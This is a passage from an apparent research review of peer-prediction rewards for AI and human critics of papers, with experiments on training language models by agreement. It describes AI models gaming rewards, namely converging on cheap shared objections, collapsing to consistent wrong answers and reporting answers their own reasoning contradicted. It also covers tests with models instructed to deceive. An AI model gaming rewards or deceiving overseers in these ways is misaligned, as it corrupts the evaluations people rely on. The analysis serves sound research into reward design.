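Under both theorems, each mechanism has at least one bad situation, but not every set of papers has to be one. If critics could detect leaks 99% of the time with almost no effort, honest work would pay more than relying on the baseline. Gao and colleagues call this a matter of luck, because the organiser can't ensure it.

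The theorems also don't cover an organiser who knows the distribution of the expensive signal, but that knowledge is not enough by itself. Suppose the organiser in the example uses the log scoring rule and correctly expects honest critics to match 68% of the time. Honest critics then score 0.68 × ln(0.68) + 0.32 × ln(0.32) ≈ −0.63 on average. Critics who go by the baseline get a higher average, 0.961 × ln(0.68) + 0.039 × ln(0.32) ≈ −0.42, and none of them gains by switching alone. To do better, an organiser must also know about the cheap signal or have some trusted verdicts, the remedy that Gao and colleagues went on to study.

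Neither theorem shows that critics will end up in the equilibrium that pays more, because Pareto dominance only compares payments. Critics may never discover that equilibrium, or may not trust their peers to join them in it. The experiments that Gao and colleagues cite had mixed results.

### When both critics have seen the flaw

Critics can fail to report a flaw even when there is no cheap signal to report instead. Waggoner and Chen's abstract example of output agreement fits critics well. Suppose 40% of papers are sound, 35% have a subtle leak and 25% have an obvious one. Anna spots both kinds of leak but cannot tell which leaks another critic would notice. Ben spots only the obvious ones. Each earns a point if their verdicts match.

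If Ben is honest, he writes "flawed" only for plain leaks. When Anna finds a leak, there is a 25/60 chance, or about 42%, that it is plain. She therefore expects that Ben will probably write "sound", and does better by writing "sound" herself. Since she also writes "sound" when there is no leak, she now gives the same verdict on every paper. Once Ben works this out, he does best by always writing "sound" too. Both then call every paper sound, even though 60% of the papers have leaks and both of them are certain of the plain ones.

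Anna and Ben both know about the leak, but Anna doesn't know that Ben has seen it, so it is not common knowledge. Waggoner and Chen define common knowledge by which cases each participant can tell apart. Anna cannot distinguish a subtle leak from a plain one, and Ben cannot distinguish a subtle leak from a sound paper. These two overlaps link all three kinds of paper, so the critics' only common knowledge about any one paper is that it comes from this batch.

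In the common-knowledge equilibrium of output agreement, both critics would write "flawed" on every paper, because most papers have leaks. Anna and Ben don't reach even that answer, because their reasoning leads them to "sound". Waggoner and Chen showed that a suitable output-agreement reward leads this kind of reasoning to the common-knowledge answer if the question asks for an average, such as an average rating. They also showed that no such reward can ensure this for questions about the most likely value or the median.

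Waggoner and Chen proved that no mechanism without verification can guarantee eliciting more than common knowledge unless its designer assumes something about who knows what. Their proof imagines, in effect, one critic who reads the code and peers who learn nothing about the paper. The peers' reports cannot depend on whether there is a leak, so whichever report is best for the critic if she finds a leak is also a best report if she finds none. She therefore never has a strict incentive to reveal whether she found one.

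The result limits what a designer can guarantee, but critics may still report something more specific in practice. Dasgupta and Ghosh get more than common knowledge from their raters because they assume that everyone who makes the effort learns about the same underlying quality. If the other critics go by the baseline, a critic who reads the code is in nearly the same position as the informed critic in the proof. The others' reports depend only slightly on whether there is a leak, so she earns only 0.058 points for reporting it.

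### How the meaning of "flawed" drifts

Critics who all look for real flaws and ignore the baseline may still not apply the standard the organiser asked for. The essay-marking model in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* also applies to criticism. In the model, a number represents each critic's impression of how serious a paper's problems are. Part of the number is common to all critics and part is private noise, and each part follows a bell curve with an average of zero. The organiser announces a threshold above which critics should write "flawed".

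Suppose the reward is output agreement and the threshold is 0.1, slightly above the average of zero. A critic with an impression of 0.11 ought to write "flawed". But part of that impression is probably noise, so a peer's impression is probably closer to the average. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* gives the peer's impression only a 48% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the critic writes "sound" to match. When other critics near the border do the same, the threshold they actually apply rises, and a new group of critics has the same reason to switch. This continues until everyone writes "sound" about every paper. If the organiser announces a threshold below zero, everyone ends up writing "flawed". A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small error starts the drift.

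The Dasgupta-Ghosh reward prevents this collapse, but the threshold for writing "flawed" drifts to the median. Suppose the common and private parts of critics' impressions vary equally, and the organiser wants critics to write "flawed" only for the worst 5% of papers. When a critic's impression of a paper lies on the border, the chance that a peer writes "flawed" is about 17%, compared with 5% for a randomly chosen paper. Writing "flawed" therefore earns 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12 points on average, and writing "sound" loses as much. While the others keep to the organiser's threshold, a critic does best by calling about a third of all papers flawed. As more critics adjust, the threshold settles at the median, and they call half of the papers flawed whatever threshold the organiser announced.

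An organiser who wanted reports of serious errors would then get "flawed" verdicts on papers with ordinary faults, even though the critics had made the effort and had not agreed on a shortcut.

The drift depends on how the shared part of critics' impressions is distributed. If the distribution is skewed, the threshold settles somewhat away from the centre, towards the longer tail. If papers fall into two well-separated groups, even output agreement can keep a useful threshold between them. The problem should therefore be worse for matters of degree, such as whether a sample is too small, than for yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a leak.

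*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* proposes asking for finer grades and letting the organiser decide afterwards which count as "flawed". With four grades, equal amounts of common and private variation, and a reward that treats neighbouring grades as agreeing, the highest threshold settles at 0.73. Under a normal distribution, about 30% of papers lie above it. The organiser therefore has more choice but still can't pick out the worst 5%.

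### Could critics who start honest stay honest?

The main counterargument is that the truthful equilibrium still exists. A critic whose peers read the code has a reason to read it too, so an honest group might stay honest even if another equilibrium would reward everyone more.

Models of learning partly support this reply. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, studied large populations whose members gradually switch to strategies that earn higher rewards. In their model, the share of people using a strategy grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the population's average reward. Under output agreement, a population that started at least half honest could end up giving the same answer to everything. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward with yes-or-no signals, every starting mix moved towards honesty. However,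 the only alternatives to honesty in that comparison were always answering yes and always answering no.

Feng (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied which ways of learning lead participants to report honestly. A "no-regret" learner does about as well in the long run as it would have done with the best single strategy, but Feng showed that this property alone does not guarantee that participants become honest. Under Correlated Agreement, participants do become honest if they adjust their strategies only according to the total reward each strategy has earned, and meet one further condition. Some standard learning algorithms meet both conditions.

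Adding the baseline to the population model changes the outcome. With the rewards from the example, the share q of critics who take the shortcut changes at the rate

q × (1 − q) × (0.526 × q − 0.122 + c).

This is negative below the tipping point and positive above it. When effort is free, a group in which 10% take the shortcut returns to honesty, while one in which 30% take it ends up with everyone taking it. So the reply is right about small lapses, but after larger ones, the learning process that restores honesty in a model without the shortcut leads critics away from honesty.

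Some groups may start on the wrong side of the tipping point, especially if the critics are still learning to find errors. Suppose they initially judge leaks correctly only 60% of the time. Two critics who read the code then earn 0.02 points each. A critic who relies on the baseline while the other reads the code earns 0.019, because the baseline predicts leaks almost as well as these beginners do. Reading the code earns less than a thousandth of a point more, which almost any effort would outweigh. Even at 70% accuracy, and if effort is ignored, the tipping point is only 9%. An AI critic that could have reached 80% accuracy with practice may therefore learn the shortcut before reading the code earns more.

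Evidence from real assessments also suggests that the incentive for honest effort can be weak. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from online courses. The gain from effort was relatively low under all of them, because peers often disagreed. The assessors were students grading coursework, so the gain may differ for expert reviewers or AI critics.

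The reply also assumes that critics change their behaviour one at a time. An equilibrium discourages a critic from deviating alone, but it doesn't prevent many from changing together. If all the critics are copies of one AI model, a single training update can move them all past the tipping point at once. Human critics can also change together without intending to. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* notes that even well-meaning participants let details such as a task's category or apparent difficulty influence how they turn an experience into a report.

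Some critics, though, will read the code whatever the reward. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's 2020 summary leaves the effect of such altruistic evaluators to future work, but the example gives a rough idea of how many are needed to stop the shortcut from being an equilibrium. Critics who always read the code have to make up more than 77% of the group, even if effort doesn't reduce a critic's payoff. If effort reduces it by 0.05 points, they have to make up more than 86%. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, by contrast, a tiny share of trusted raters was enough to remove the equilibrium in which nobody works.

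## What happens when people or AI models are rewarded for agreement?

The theorems show which equilibria exist, but not which one people will choose. Miller and colleagues expected honesty to be the natural choice, because participants have little chance to coordinate on anything else and many prefer not to lie. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction scheme. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and explained the reward with a story about Halloween.

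In the story, each player is a child who visits a house with some friends. The house gives out M&M's and gummy bears. It is equally likely to be type A, which gives out M&M's 20% of the time, or type B, which gives them out 70% of the time, and the children don't know which type it is. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check the claims, and pays each child according to what that child and the others claimed. The sweet is the signal and the claim is the report.

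Most participants played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims and a table of the payments. Each earned $1 for taking part plus their average reward per round. Honesty was always an equilibrium. The second payment rule, for example, was output agreement, which paid $1.50 for a claim that matched another player's and $0.10 for any other claim. If a child had gummy bears, there was a 66% chance that another child had them too, so the best response to honest players was to be honest.

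| Payment rule | Reward if all are honest | Reward if all always make the same claim | Average reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | $1.13 |
| 2: matching on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | $1.05 |
| 3: identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.87 |
| 4: identical claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | $0.57 |

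Under the first rule, the share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's regardless of what they received rose from 8% to about 46%. At most about 5% of groups ended up honest. Under the second rule, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, although M&M's would have paid the same. Gummy bears made up 55% of all sweets, and players said in the exit survey that they coordinated on them because they were slightly more common. They converged on something everyone knew before receiving a sweet, much as Waggoner and Chen's result about common knowledge would suggest.

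As intended, the third and fourth rules made this kind of coordination difficult or unprofitable. Fewer than 5% of groups reached an equilibrium of fixed claims under the third rule, and fewer than 2% under the fourth. But no group became honest under either rule. Under the third, more than half of the players used a strategy close to claiming at random.

The result for the fourth rule matters most for later mechanisms. Like the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward, this rule paid more for universal honesty than for identical claims, but that did not make people honest. This may be partly because the rule was complex, since a player's reward depended on exactly how many of the three others had claimed M&M's. Players also earned slightly more on average than they would have if everyone had been honest.

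Two-thirds of the 411 people who played alone for a flat $0.90 per round were honest in every round, compared with 15% to 20% of players under the first, third and fourth rules. Gao, Mao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm where honest reporting takes about as much effort as strategic reporting.

Lehmann raises two objections to applying this result more widely. First, the game was unusually easy to exploit, because the same players met for many rounds. Second, honesty took no effort, since a player only had to look at the sweet, and a flat fee works best when there is no work to avoid. The flat-fee players also had nobody to imitate. The objection about effort is serious for research critique, where finding an error may take hours. The objection about repetition is weaker for AI critics, because a model encounters the same reward many thousands of times during training.

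### When information takes effort

Lehmann's review describes an experiment in which gathering information took effort. Participants had to say which of two boxes was correct. They could draw marbles from the correct box as evidence, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. One group received a flat fee, a second placed bets that depended on other participants' answers, and a third placed bets on the true answer. The organisers explained the rewards in full and did not hint that honesty was best.

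People who bet on each other's answers did significantly more of the extra tasks than people on a flat fee, though fewer than people who bet on the truth. Those who did more tasks also gave more accurate answers. This is good evidence that an agreement-based reward can motivate effort. However, marbles were the only new evidence participants could gather about the box, so they had no obvious feature to report instead.

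Other positive results come from forecasting. Karger and colleagues (2021), whose work Lehmann also reviews, asked 1,284 people to make ten forecasts. Some participants earned more for predicting what a team of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, would say. This group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people paid a flat fee. They were about as accurate as those of people paid according to real outcomes, and the two groups spent as much time and consulted as many sources as each other. But the superforecasters' own rewards depended on real outcomes, and participants may have expected the superforecasters' predictions to be close to the truth. The experiment therefore supports paying people to agree with a trusted group, which critics who are all learning from one another don't have.

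Many studies have examined the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scheme that asks participants for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. In several of them, people became more honest. For example, they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names, even when each claim earned them a small payment. But in most of these studies, the organisers told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the reward. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that such studies test the effect of the assurance, whether or not it is true. In one experiment, participants received no assurance and saw only their scores, and their false claims still declined as the survey went on. In another, showing scores added little to the effect of the assurance.

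An assurance of this kind cannot replace a sound reward for an AI model in training, because the training algorithm adjusts the model according to the scores its answers receive, regardless of any promise in the prompt.

Data quality improved slightly but significantly in two smaller trials of a related scheme, one with students grading each other in a real class and one with online workers. A 2020 trial by Mandal and colleagues tested whether peer prediction helps with long-term forecasting, but Lehmann judges it unconvincing. Every group predicted worse than random guessing would have. The organisers also compared participants' reports with averages from an earlier forecasting tournament, whose entrants had been rewarded for accuracy, so participants were not really scored against one another.

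The evidence on people is therefore mixed. Rewarding agreement has sometimes increased effort and honesty, but in the most informative studies that found these gains, participants either had no attractive shortcut or had to predict a trusted group's answers.

### What counts as effort for an AI model?

For an AI model, which doesn't get tired or value its free time, the simplest interpretation of effort in these theories is computation. A language model reasons by producing text, and developers may limit the length of that text or penalize it slightly. Reading 40,000 lines of code uses up much of the allowance, while noticing that a table has no baseline takes a sentence. If a developer subtracts 0.001 points for every thousand words of reasoning and finding the leak takes 50,000 words, the penalty is 0.05 points, the same as in the earlier example. Using tools adds to the effort, because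 an analysis takes time to run, often fails, and returns output that the model has to read.

Effort matters even if the developer doesn't penalise the model for using computation, because some behaviours are harder to learn than others. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several responses and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so it cannot reinforce a behaviour that the model never tries.

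Suppose a model traces the data files properly in one of every 200 reviews but mentions a missing baseline in half of them. If reviews are rewarded for agreeing, tracing the files is rewarded only when both reviews do it. Two independent reviews will both trace the files in about one pair in 40,000, but both will mention the baseline in one pair in four. Training will therefore reinforce the shortcut of mentioning a baseline many times before two thorough reviews first agree.

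Models can also find an easier way to earn a reward when it is perfectly accurate. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained small language models on as few as eight maths problems with known answers. A Llama model came close to its maximum training reward after 55 steps and improved by about 11 percentage points on a standard maths test. A Qwen model that had seen more maths in earlier training took 302 steps and improved by about 30 points. The Llama models had memorised answers, and the reasoning they gave often didn't support those answers. A fast rise in training reward can therefore mean that a model has found an easier way to earn it.

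### Why do copies of one model agree without communicating?

The players in *Trick or Treat* often needed several rounds to coordinate, but copies of one AI model are coordinated from the start. Given the same paper and instructions, they assign the same probability to every possible objection, and their reviews differ only through random sampling. If the model mentions a missing baseline in 90% of reviews of papers that lack one, two copies will both mention it 81% of the time, but if it reports a leak in 5% of reviews of leaky papers, both copies will report it only 0.25% of the time.

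Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. The earlier worked example assumed that critics' errors were independent, so two critics who were each right 80% of the time agreed on 68% of papers. If two copies misread the same code in the same way, they could each be right 80% of the time and agree on every paper. The Dasgupta-Ghosh reward would then give each of them 0.50 points for reading the code, or 0.45 after subtracting 0.05 for effort. That is much more than the 0.13 they would keep if their errors were independent, but still slightly less than the 0.46 they could earn from the baseline shortcut. The organiser would see perfect agreement even though both critics were wrong about one paper in five.

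### What does the theory of learning agents assume?

Feng's proof that some learners become honest under Correlated Agreement also shows why a low-effort signal could prevent this.

Two learners, Alice and Bob, answer "yes" or "no" about a series of items. In each round, each learner can answer honestly, give the opposite answer, say "yes" regardless of the item, or say "no" regardless. Alice gains a point if her answer matches Bob's on the same item, and loses a point if it matches his answer on the previous item. She keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned so far and tends to choose the one with the highest total.

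The total for always answering "yes" stays between −1 and 1, however long the game lasts, because this strategy gains a point whenever Bob says "yes" and loses that point in the next round. The total for honesty can keep growing. Once both learners have earned a lot from honesty, each chooses it more often, which makes it more rewarding for the other. Eventually both are honest, or both report the opposite of what they see. An organiser who knows which answer should be more common can tell these two outcomes apart.

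Learners could also use a fifth strategy, which is to answer "yes" whenever the baseline is missing. Its total grows, unlike the total for a fixed answer. In the earlier example, it grows by about 46 points every hundred rounds if both learners use this strategy, compared with 18 points if both are honest. The process that makes honesty self-reinforcing in Feng's proof can therefore make this shortcut self-reinforcing too.

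The proof also assumes that signals are yes-or-no, that each kind of match is more likely than each kind of mismatch, and that all items come from the same distribution. Alice must know what every strategy would have earned in each round, including those she didn't choose, whereas a language model in reinforcement learning usually gets a score only for the answers it produced. Alice must also stop experimenting quickly enough as one strategy gains a lead over the others. A later revision added this condition to repair the theorem published in 2022.

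Feng uses a simple counterexample to show that the no-regret property alone is not enough. In it, two no-regret learners follow a fixed sequence of answers that does not depend on the items.

The accompanying simulations add little support for the theorem. The code generated signals that did not satisfy the assumption about matches, and the measure of convergence also counted pairs that settled on an uninformative answer.

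### Training a model on a peer-prediction score

Qiu and colleagues tested the log-probability reward described earlier on real language models. Two models, the source and the target, answer a question independently. A third model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely the target's exact answer was, once with the source's answer in view and once without it. If the source's answer raises the log-probability of the target's answer from −300 to −280, for example, the source scores 20.

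The expert needs little ability of its own. Before each estimate, it sees three other questions with the target's answers, so it can learn the target's habits. When it predicts with the source's help, it also sees the source's answers to those questions. The score covers the whole written answer, which is mostly reasoning, so it can reward two models for approaching a problem the same way as well as for reaching the same conclusion.

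For the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, including mathematics, law and medicine, and asked for written answers even where the original question was multiple choice. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. Each copy had 8 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as the expert, which had 135 million.

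The experiment had three steps:

- They first trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy.
- They then scored answers with peer prediction and built 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer.
- Finally, they trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring answer in each pair.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy. They also tried building the pairs from the ratings of a judge, a model that grades each answer from 1 to 10. Peer prediction with the tiny expert worked better than a judge of the same size and one with 7 billion parameters.

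In a separate test of how well scores reveal deception, judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on an informant, so an honest informant helps them more, and a deceptive one harms them more, than a knowledgeable juror who can work out the answer alone.

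These results are encouraging for honesty, but several details limit what they imply for critics. Three of the four participants were honest, so a deceptive answer usually had to predict an honest one. The researchers also computed the scores before training, so the model could not keep searching for new answers that scored well. Peer-prediction training had little effect on models that nobody had trained to deceive. It seems to have restored honesty that the model had lost, and there is no sign that it taught models to find out more.

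The relationship between score and correctness was also weak. Among the experts, the one with 0.5 billion parameters gave the highest correlation across individual answers, at 0.19. With experts of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.04 and −0.16), so higher scores tended to go with wrong answers. A judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, which is true but doesn't explain the negative ones. When they averaged scores by subject, the correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

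The appendix reports an experiment with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, in which one, two or three copies had instructions to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one copy was deceptive, but higher when two or three were.

Results were better with an expert of 360 million parameters, but mixed when three of the four participants deceived. Qiu and colleagues also calculated what each participant would have scored by switching alone between honesty and deception. On this measure, honest participants scored higher overall with the smaller expert, no matter how many of the others deceived.

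These deceivers were all told to give false but convincing answers, but they hadn't agreed on what to say. Critics who all rely on the same visible feature could be much better coordinated. To check whether their score simply favours whatever an honest majority says, Qiu and colleagues used models from different developers and groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Small experts still detected deception well. This partly answers the worry about similarity, but every deceiver in these tests was giving wrong answers, while a critic who reports a missing baseline is telling the truth.

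Qiu and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case either. The theorems concern a participant who has one personal answer and considers misreporting it while the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to future research, and they did not test the method on critiques.

### Training on majority agreement

Other researchers have trained models on a reward much closer to output agreement. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a point, so the method in effect rewards copies of one model for agreeing with each other. It needs no answer key and often improves accuracy at first.

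*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealised training, rewarding a model for agreement among its answers drives the probability of its most likely answer to 100%, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose the model faces ten questions. On seven, the right answer is the most likely and comes up 60% of the time. On the other three, a wrong answer is the most likely and the right one comes up 30% of the time. Training raises the model's average accuracy from 51% to 70%. But the model now always gets those three questions wrong, and since its attempts never differ, more training on the same reward can't correct them.

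Which answer wins can also depend on chance, because the votes come from random samples. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training on a fixed set of answers as a race between the leading ones, in which an early lead can become permanent.

*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The share of attempts that agreed with the majority rose much faster than when the same model trained on the true answers. It soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off around step 125.

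Longer training can even lower accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports experiments in which accuracy on questions outside the training set rose to a peak and then collapsed. The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the reward, because the model had learned to give consistent answers regardless of whether they were right. The paper argues that this is especially likely when consistency is easier to learn than the task itself.

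Rahman and colleagues found such consistency in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. After training on majority votes, it began answering "0" to quite different science problems, even though the correct answer appeared in its own reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found a similar failure, in which the reasoning stayed largely intact but the model submitted a wrong answer that it could repeat consistently. These models could still solve the problems but had learned to report something else, much like the expert critic who finds the leak and mentions only the baseline.

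Majority training doesn't always fail. Rahman and colleagues found that models with strong relevant knowledge from earlier training could improve without true answers, and that a weaker Llama model could do so after training on worked examples of reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) analyses whole batches of questions to explain why wrong labels need not ruin training. In its account, unrelated errors on different questions can largely cancel out, while errors that all push the model in the same direction add up. By the same reasoning, a shortcut that works on many papers would be particularly harmful to critics.

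A peer-prediction reward would have prevented the most extreme of these collapses. A model that answers "0" to everything earns a perfect score under majority voting, but nothing on average under the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward. It would also earn nothing under Qiu and colleagues' score if the expert already expected the target to answer "0". Models trained on majority votes can therefore find and exploit an easy way to agree, but they may not do so under every agreement-based reward. However, the protection against "0" wouldn't work against comments about missing baselines, because those vary from paper to paper.

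The safeguards developed for majority training have a similar gap. *Co-rewarding* adds rephrased versions of each question, which kept the accuracy of the votes stable in its experiments. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes another method that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over. The survey notes that such safeguards still tie the reward to the model's own answers. Rephrasing helps when answers depend on a question's wording, but some flaws, such as a missing baseline in a paper, don't depend on wording.

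## Do AI critics already raise the same generic objections?

The experiments described so far rewarded people or models for agreeing about sweets, forecasts and exam questions, not flaws in research. But AI models already review thousands of research papers with no reward for agreeing with each other, and those reviews give some idea of what critics would converge on if they were rewarded for agreeing.

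AI-generated reviews are often criticised as generic. In *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed systems that generate reviews and list overly positive and generic feedback among the limitations of simply prompting a general-purpose model. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that existing systems produce formulaic lists of strengths and weaknesses.

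The complaint that AI critics raise the same generic objections combines three questions that need separate measurements: whether a critic repeats an objection across papers, whether different critics raise the same objection to one paper, and whether the objection is right. Suppose two AI critics review 100 papers, 50 of which lack a baseline. If both write "no baseline" on exactly those 50, they repeat themselves a lot and always agree, but they are always right. If both misread the same unusual table in one paper, they agree on an objection that is specific to that paper but wrong.

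### The shuffle test

The shuffle test measures how specific reviews are to the papers they discuss. A researcher counts the points that an AI review shares with a human review of the same paper, then swaps in AI reviews of other papers and counts again. If the AI reviews were pure boilerplate, the swap would not change the count. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) applied this test to feedback from a language model and concluded that the feedback was specific to each paper.

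Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, made a similar comparison using real conference and journal reviews, whether written by people or AI models. He used a language model to split each review into separate criticisms and match those that stated the same problem. On average, two reviews of the same paper shared 11.1% of their criticisms, as a proportion of the shorter list, while reviews of different papers shared 0.4%. The second figure is low partly because criticisms matched only if they stated the same problem in the same element of the paper. Complaints about missing baselines in two different papers would often not match, even though the same habit may have produced both.

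Looser measures find more repetition. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) generated AI reviews of 60 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical.

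| | Reviews of the same paper | Reviews of different papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.811 | 0.470 |
| AI reviewers | 0.882 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

AI reviews were more alike in both columns. But subtracting the second column from the first, as the shuffle test would, gives 0.34 for human reviewers, 0.24 for GPT-5.1 and 0.33 for Claude. On this rough calculation, the extra similarity between AI reviews of the same paper is no greater than the extra similarity between AI reviews in general. Much of it could therefore be house style. (The calculation is rough because similarities of this kind don't subtract cleanly, and because the figures for different papers compare each model only with itself.)

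The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A stock opening can still introduce a specific question. The effect was also much smaller outside the simulation. Among the 75,800 reviews that ICLR received in 2026, average similarity across papers was 0.486 for those a detector labelled as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest.

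The choice of measure can determine the result. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), AI reviews shared far more words with human reviews of the same paper than human reviews of different papers shared with each other. BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of them, hardly separated the two cases.

Even a clear pass on the shuffle test rules out only boilerplate. It doesn't show that the critics read the code, because the test works the same way as the subtraction in the Dasgupta-Ghosh reward, and critics who judged every paper by its baseline would pass easily.

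### How often do AI reviewers agree about one paper?

The most careful comparison of AI and human reviewers is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). It covers the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and reviews of the same manuscripts by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms.

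To measure agreement between reviewers, Kim and colleagues paired each criticism with every criticism from the other reviewers of the same paper. They then used a language model, checked against 164 hand-labelled pairs, to judge whether both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper. The criticisms matched in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers, and 5.1% of pairs with one of each.

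The sixfold difference between the first two figures arises partly because the AI reviewers made fewer points. If two reviewers make the same four points, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%, but if they make the same nine points, only 9 of 81 match, or 11%. The AI reviewers, who were limited to five points, averaged 4.2, while the human reviewers averaged 8.8. Relative to what identical lists would produce, the AI reviewers agreed about three times as much as the humans. Their rate was also not far below that of identical lists, unless single points often matched several others. The limit itself may have increased agreement, since reviewers who can make only a few points tend to choose the most prominent ones.

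Different models agreed most readily on which parts of a paper to comment on. A single AI reviewer commented on the same parts of the paper as 64.2% of a human reviewer's points, compared with 43.8% for a second human. But it made the same criticism in only 27.1% of cases, about the same as the second human's 25.8%. So replacing one human reviewer with an AI model would reduce the variety of a panel's criticism only a little, but replacing all of them would reduce it a lot.

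Agreement has also increased in real reviewing. Gusev found that two ICLR reviews of the same paper shared 12.0% of their criticisms in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. The average review contained about as many criticisms as before, but a third review added 5.46 new ones instead of 6.12. (His percentages count shared points relative to the shorter list, so they are not comparable with the pair rates above.)

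AI use probably accounts for some of this increase. In the 2026 and 2027 data, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper. To check whether shared style could explain this, Gusev had a model rewrite pairs of older human reviews while keeping their content. Rewriting raised the measured overlap by less than one percentage point. He also applied the detector to reviews from 2020 to 2023, before AI-written reviews were common, and found no comparable gap in overlap between reviews with high and low detector scores.

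These checks make AI use a plausible cause but do not establish it. The detector flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, and overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Reviewers who use AI may also differ from those who don't in other ways, such as how much time they have.

Two other results suggest that repeated reviews from one system add little. *ScholarPeer* (2026) scored the diversity of reviews at 0.43 for human committees, 0.31 for its own system of several cooperating models, and only 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) collected 30 reports from each model on each of 58 papers, and each model's reports were nearly the same every time.

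In the same experiment, ChatGPT-4o received either the full text or only the title and abstract, and the average similarity between the two kinds of report ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. Reading the rest of the paper apparently changed the reports little, as would be expected if they relied mostly on information in the abstract. But text similarity also picks up shared phrasing, and the task was to score research quality, so the same may not be true of a critic searching for mistakes.

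### What do AI reviewers notice?

The missing baseline is a realistic example. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three language models reviewed ICLR papers and criticised insufficient baseline comparisons more often than the human reviewers did. The humans wrote more often about computational efficiency and the resources a method needs.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) grouped the comments that human reviewers and three AI systems made on 70 machine-learning papers. The AI systems wrote 61% of all comments but 68% of those about experiments and evaluation. One typical comment was that a results table had no measure of variability and no significance tests, which a reader can see from the table alone. Human reviewers wrote the other 39% of comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as doubts about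 its novelty. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave novelty too little attention, so this gap seems to have persisted through several generations of models.

However, AI reviewers do more than skim. Gusev cites a study by Ghosh and colleagues in which more than half of the weaknesses AI reviewers listed came from the appendix, which many human reviewers never open. Some common objections also require knowledge of the field. A reviewer can see in seconds that a paper has no baseline, but must know the field to notice that it omits the strongest competing method.

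Some AI reviewers also list more objections than people do, which makes overlap more likely whatever the objections are. *PRAIB* (2026) counted an average of 5.58 weaknesses per human review and 10.22 per GPT-5 review, although a DeepSeek model averaged only 4.33.

### Are the common objections right?

In the study of *Nature*-family papers, scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper and 79% for the one they rated worst. They also considered the AI reviewers' correct criticisms more significant, on average, than those of the best human. The AI reviewers could open supplementary files, run code and search the web, so the result may not extend to a model that receives only the text.

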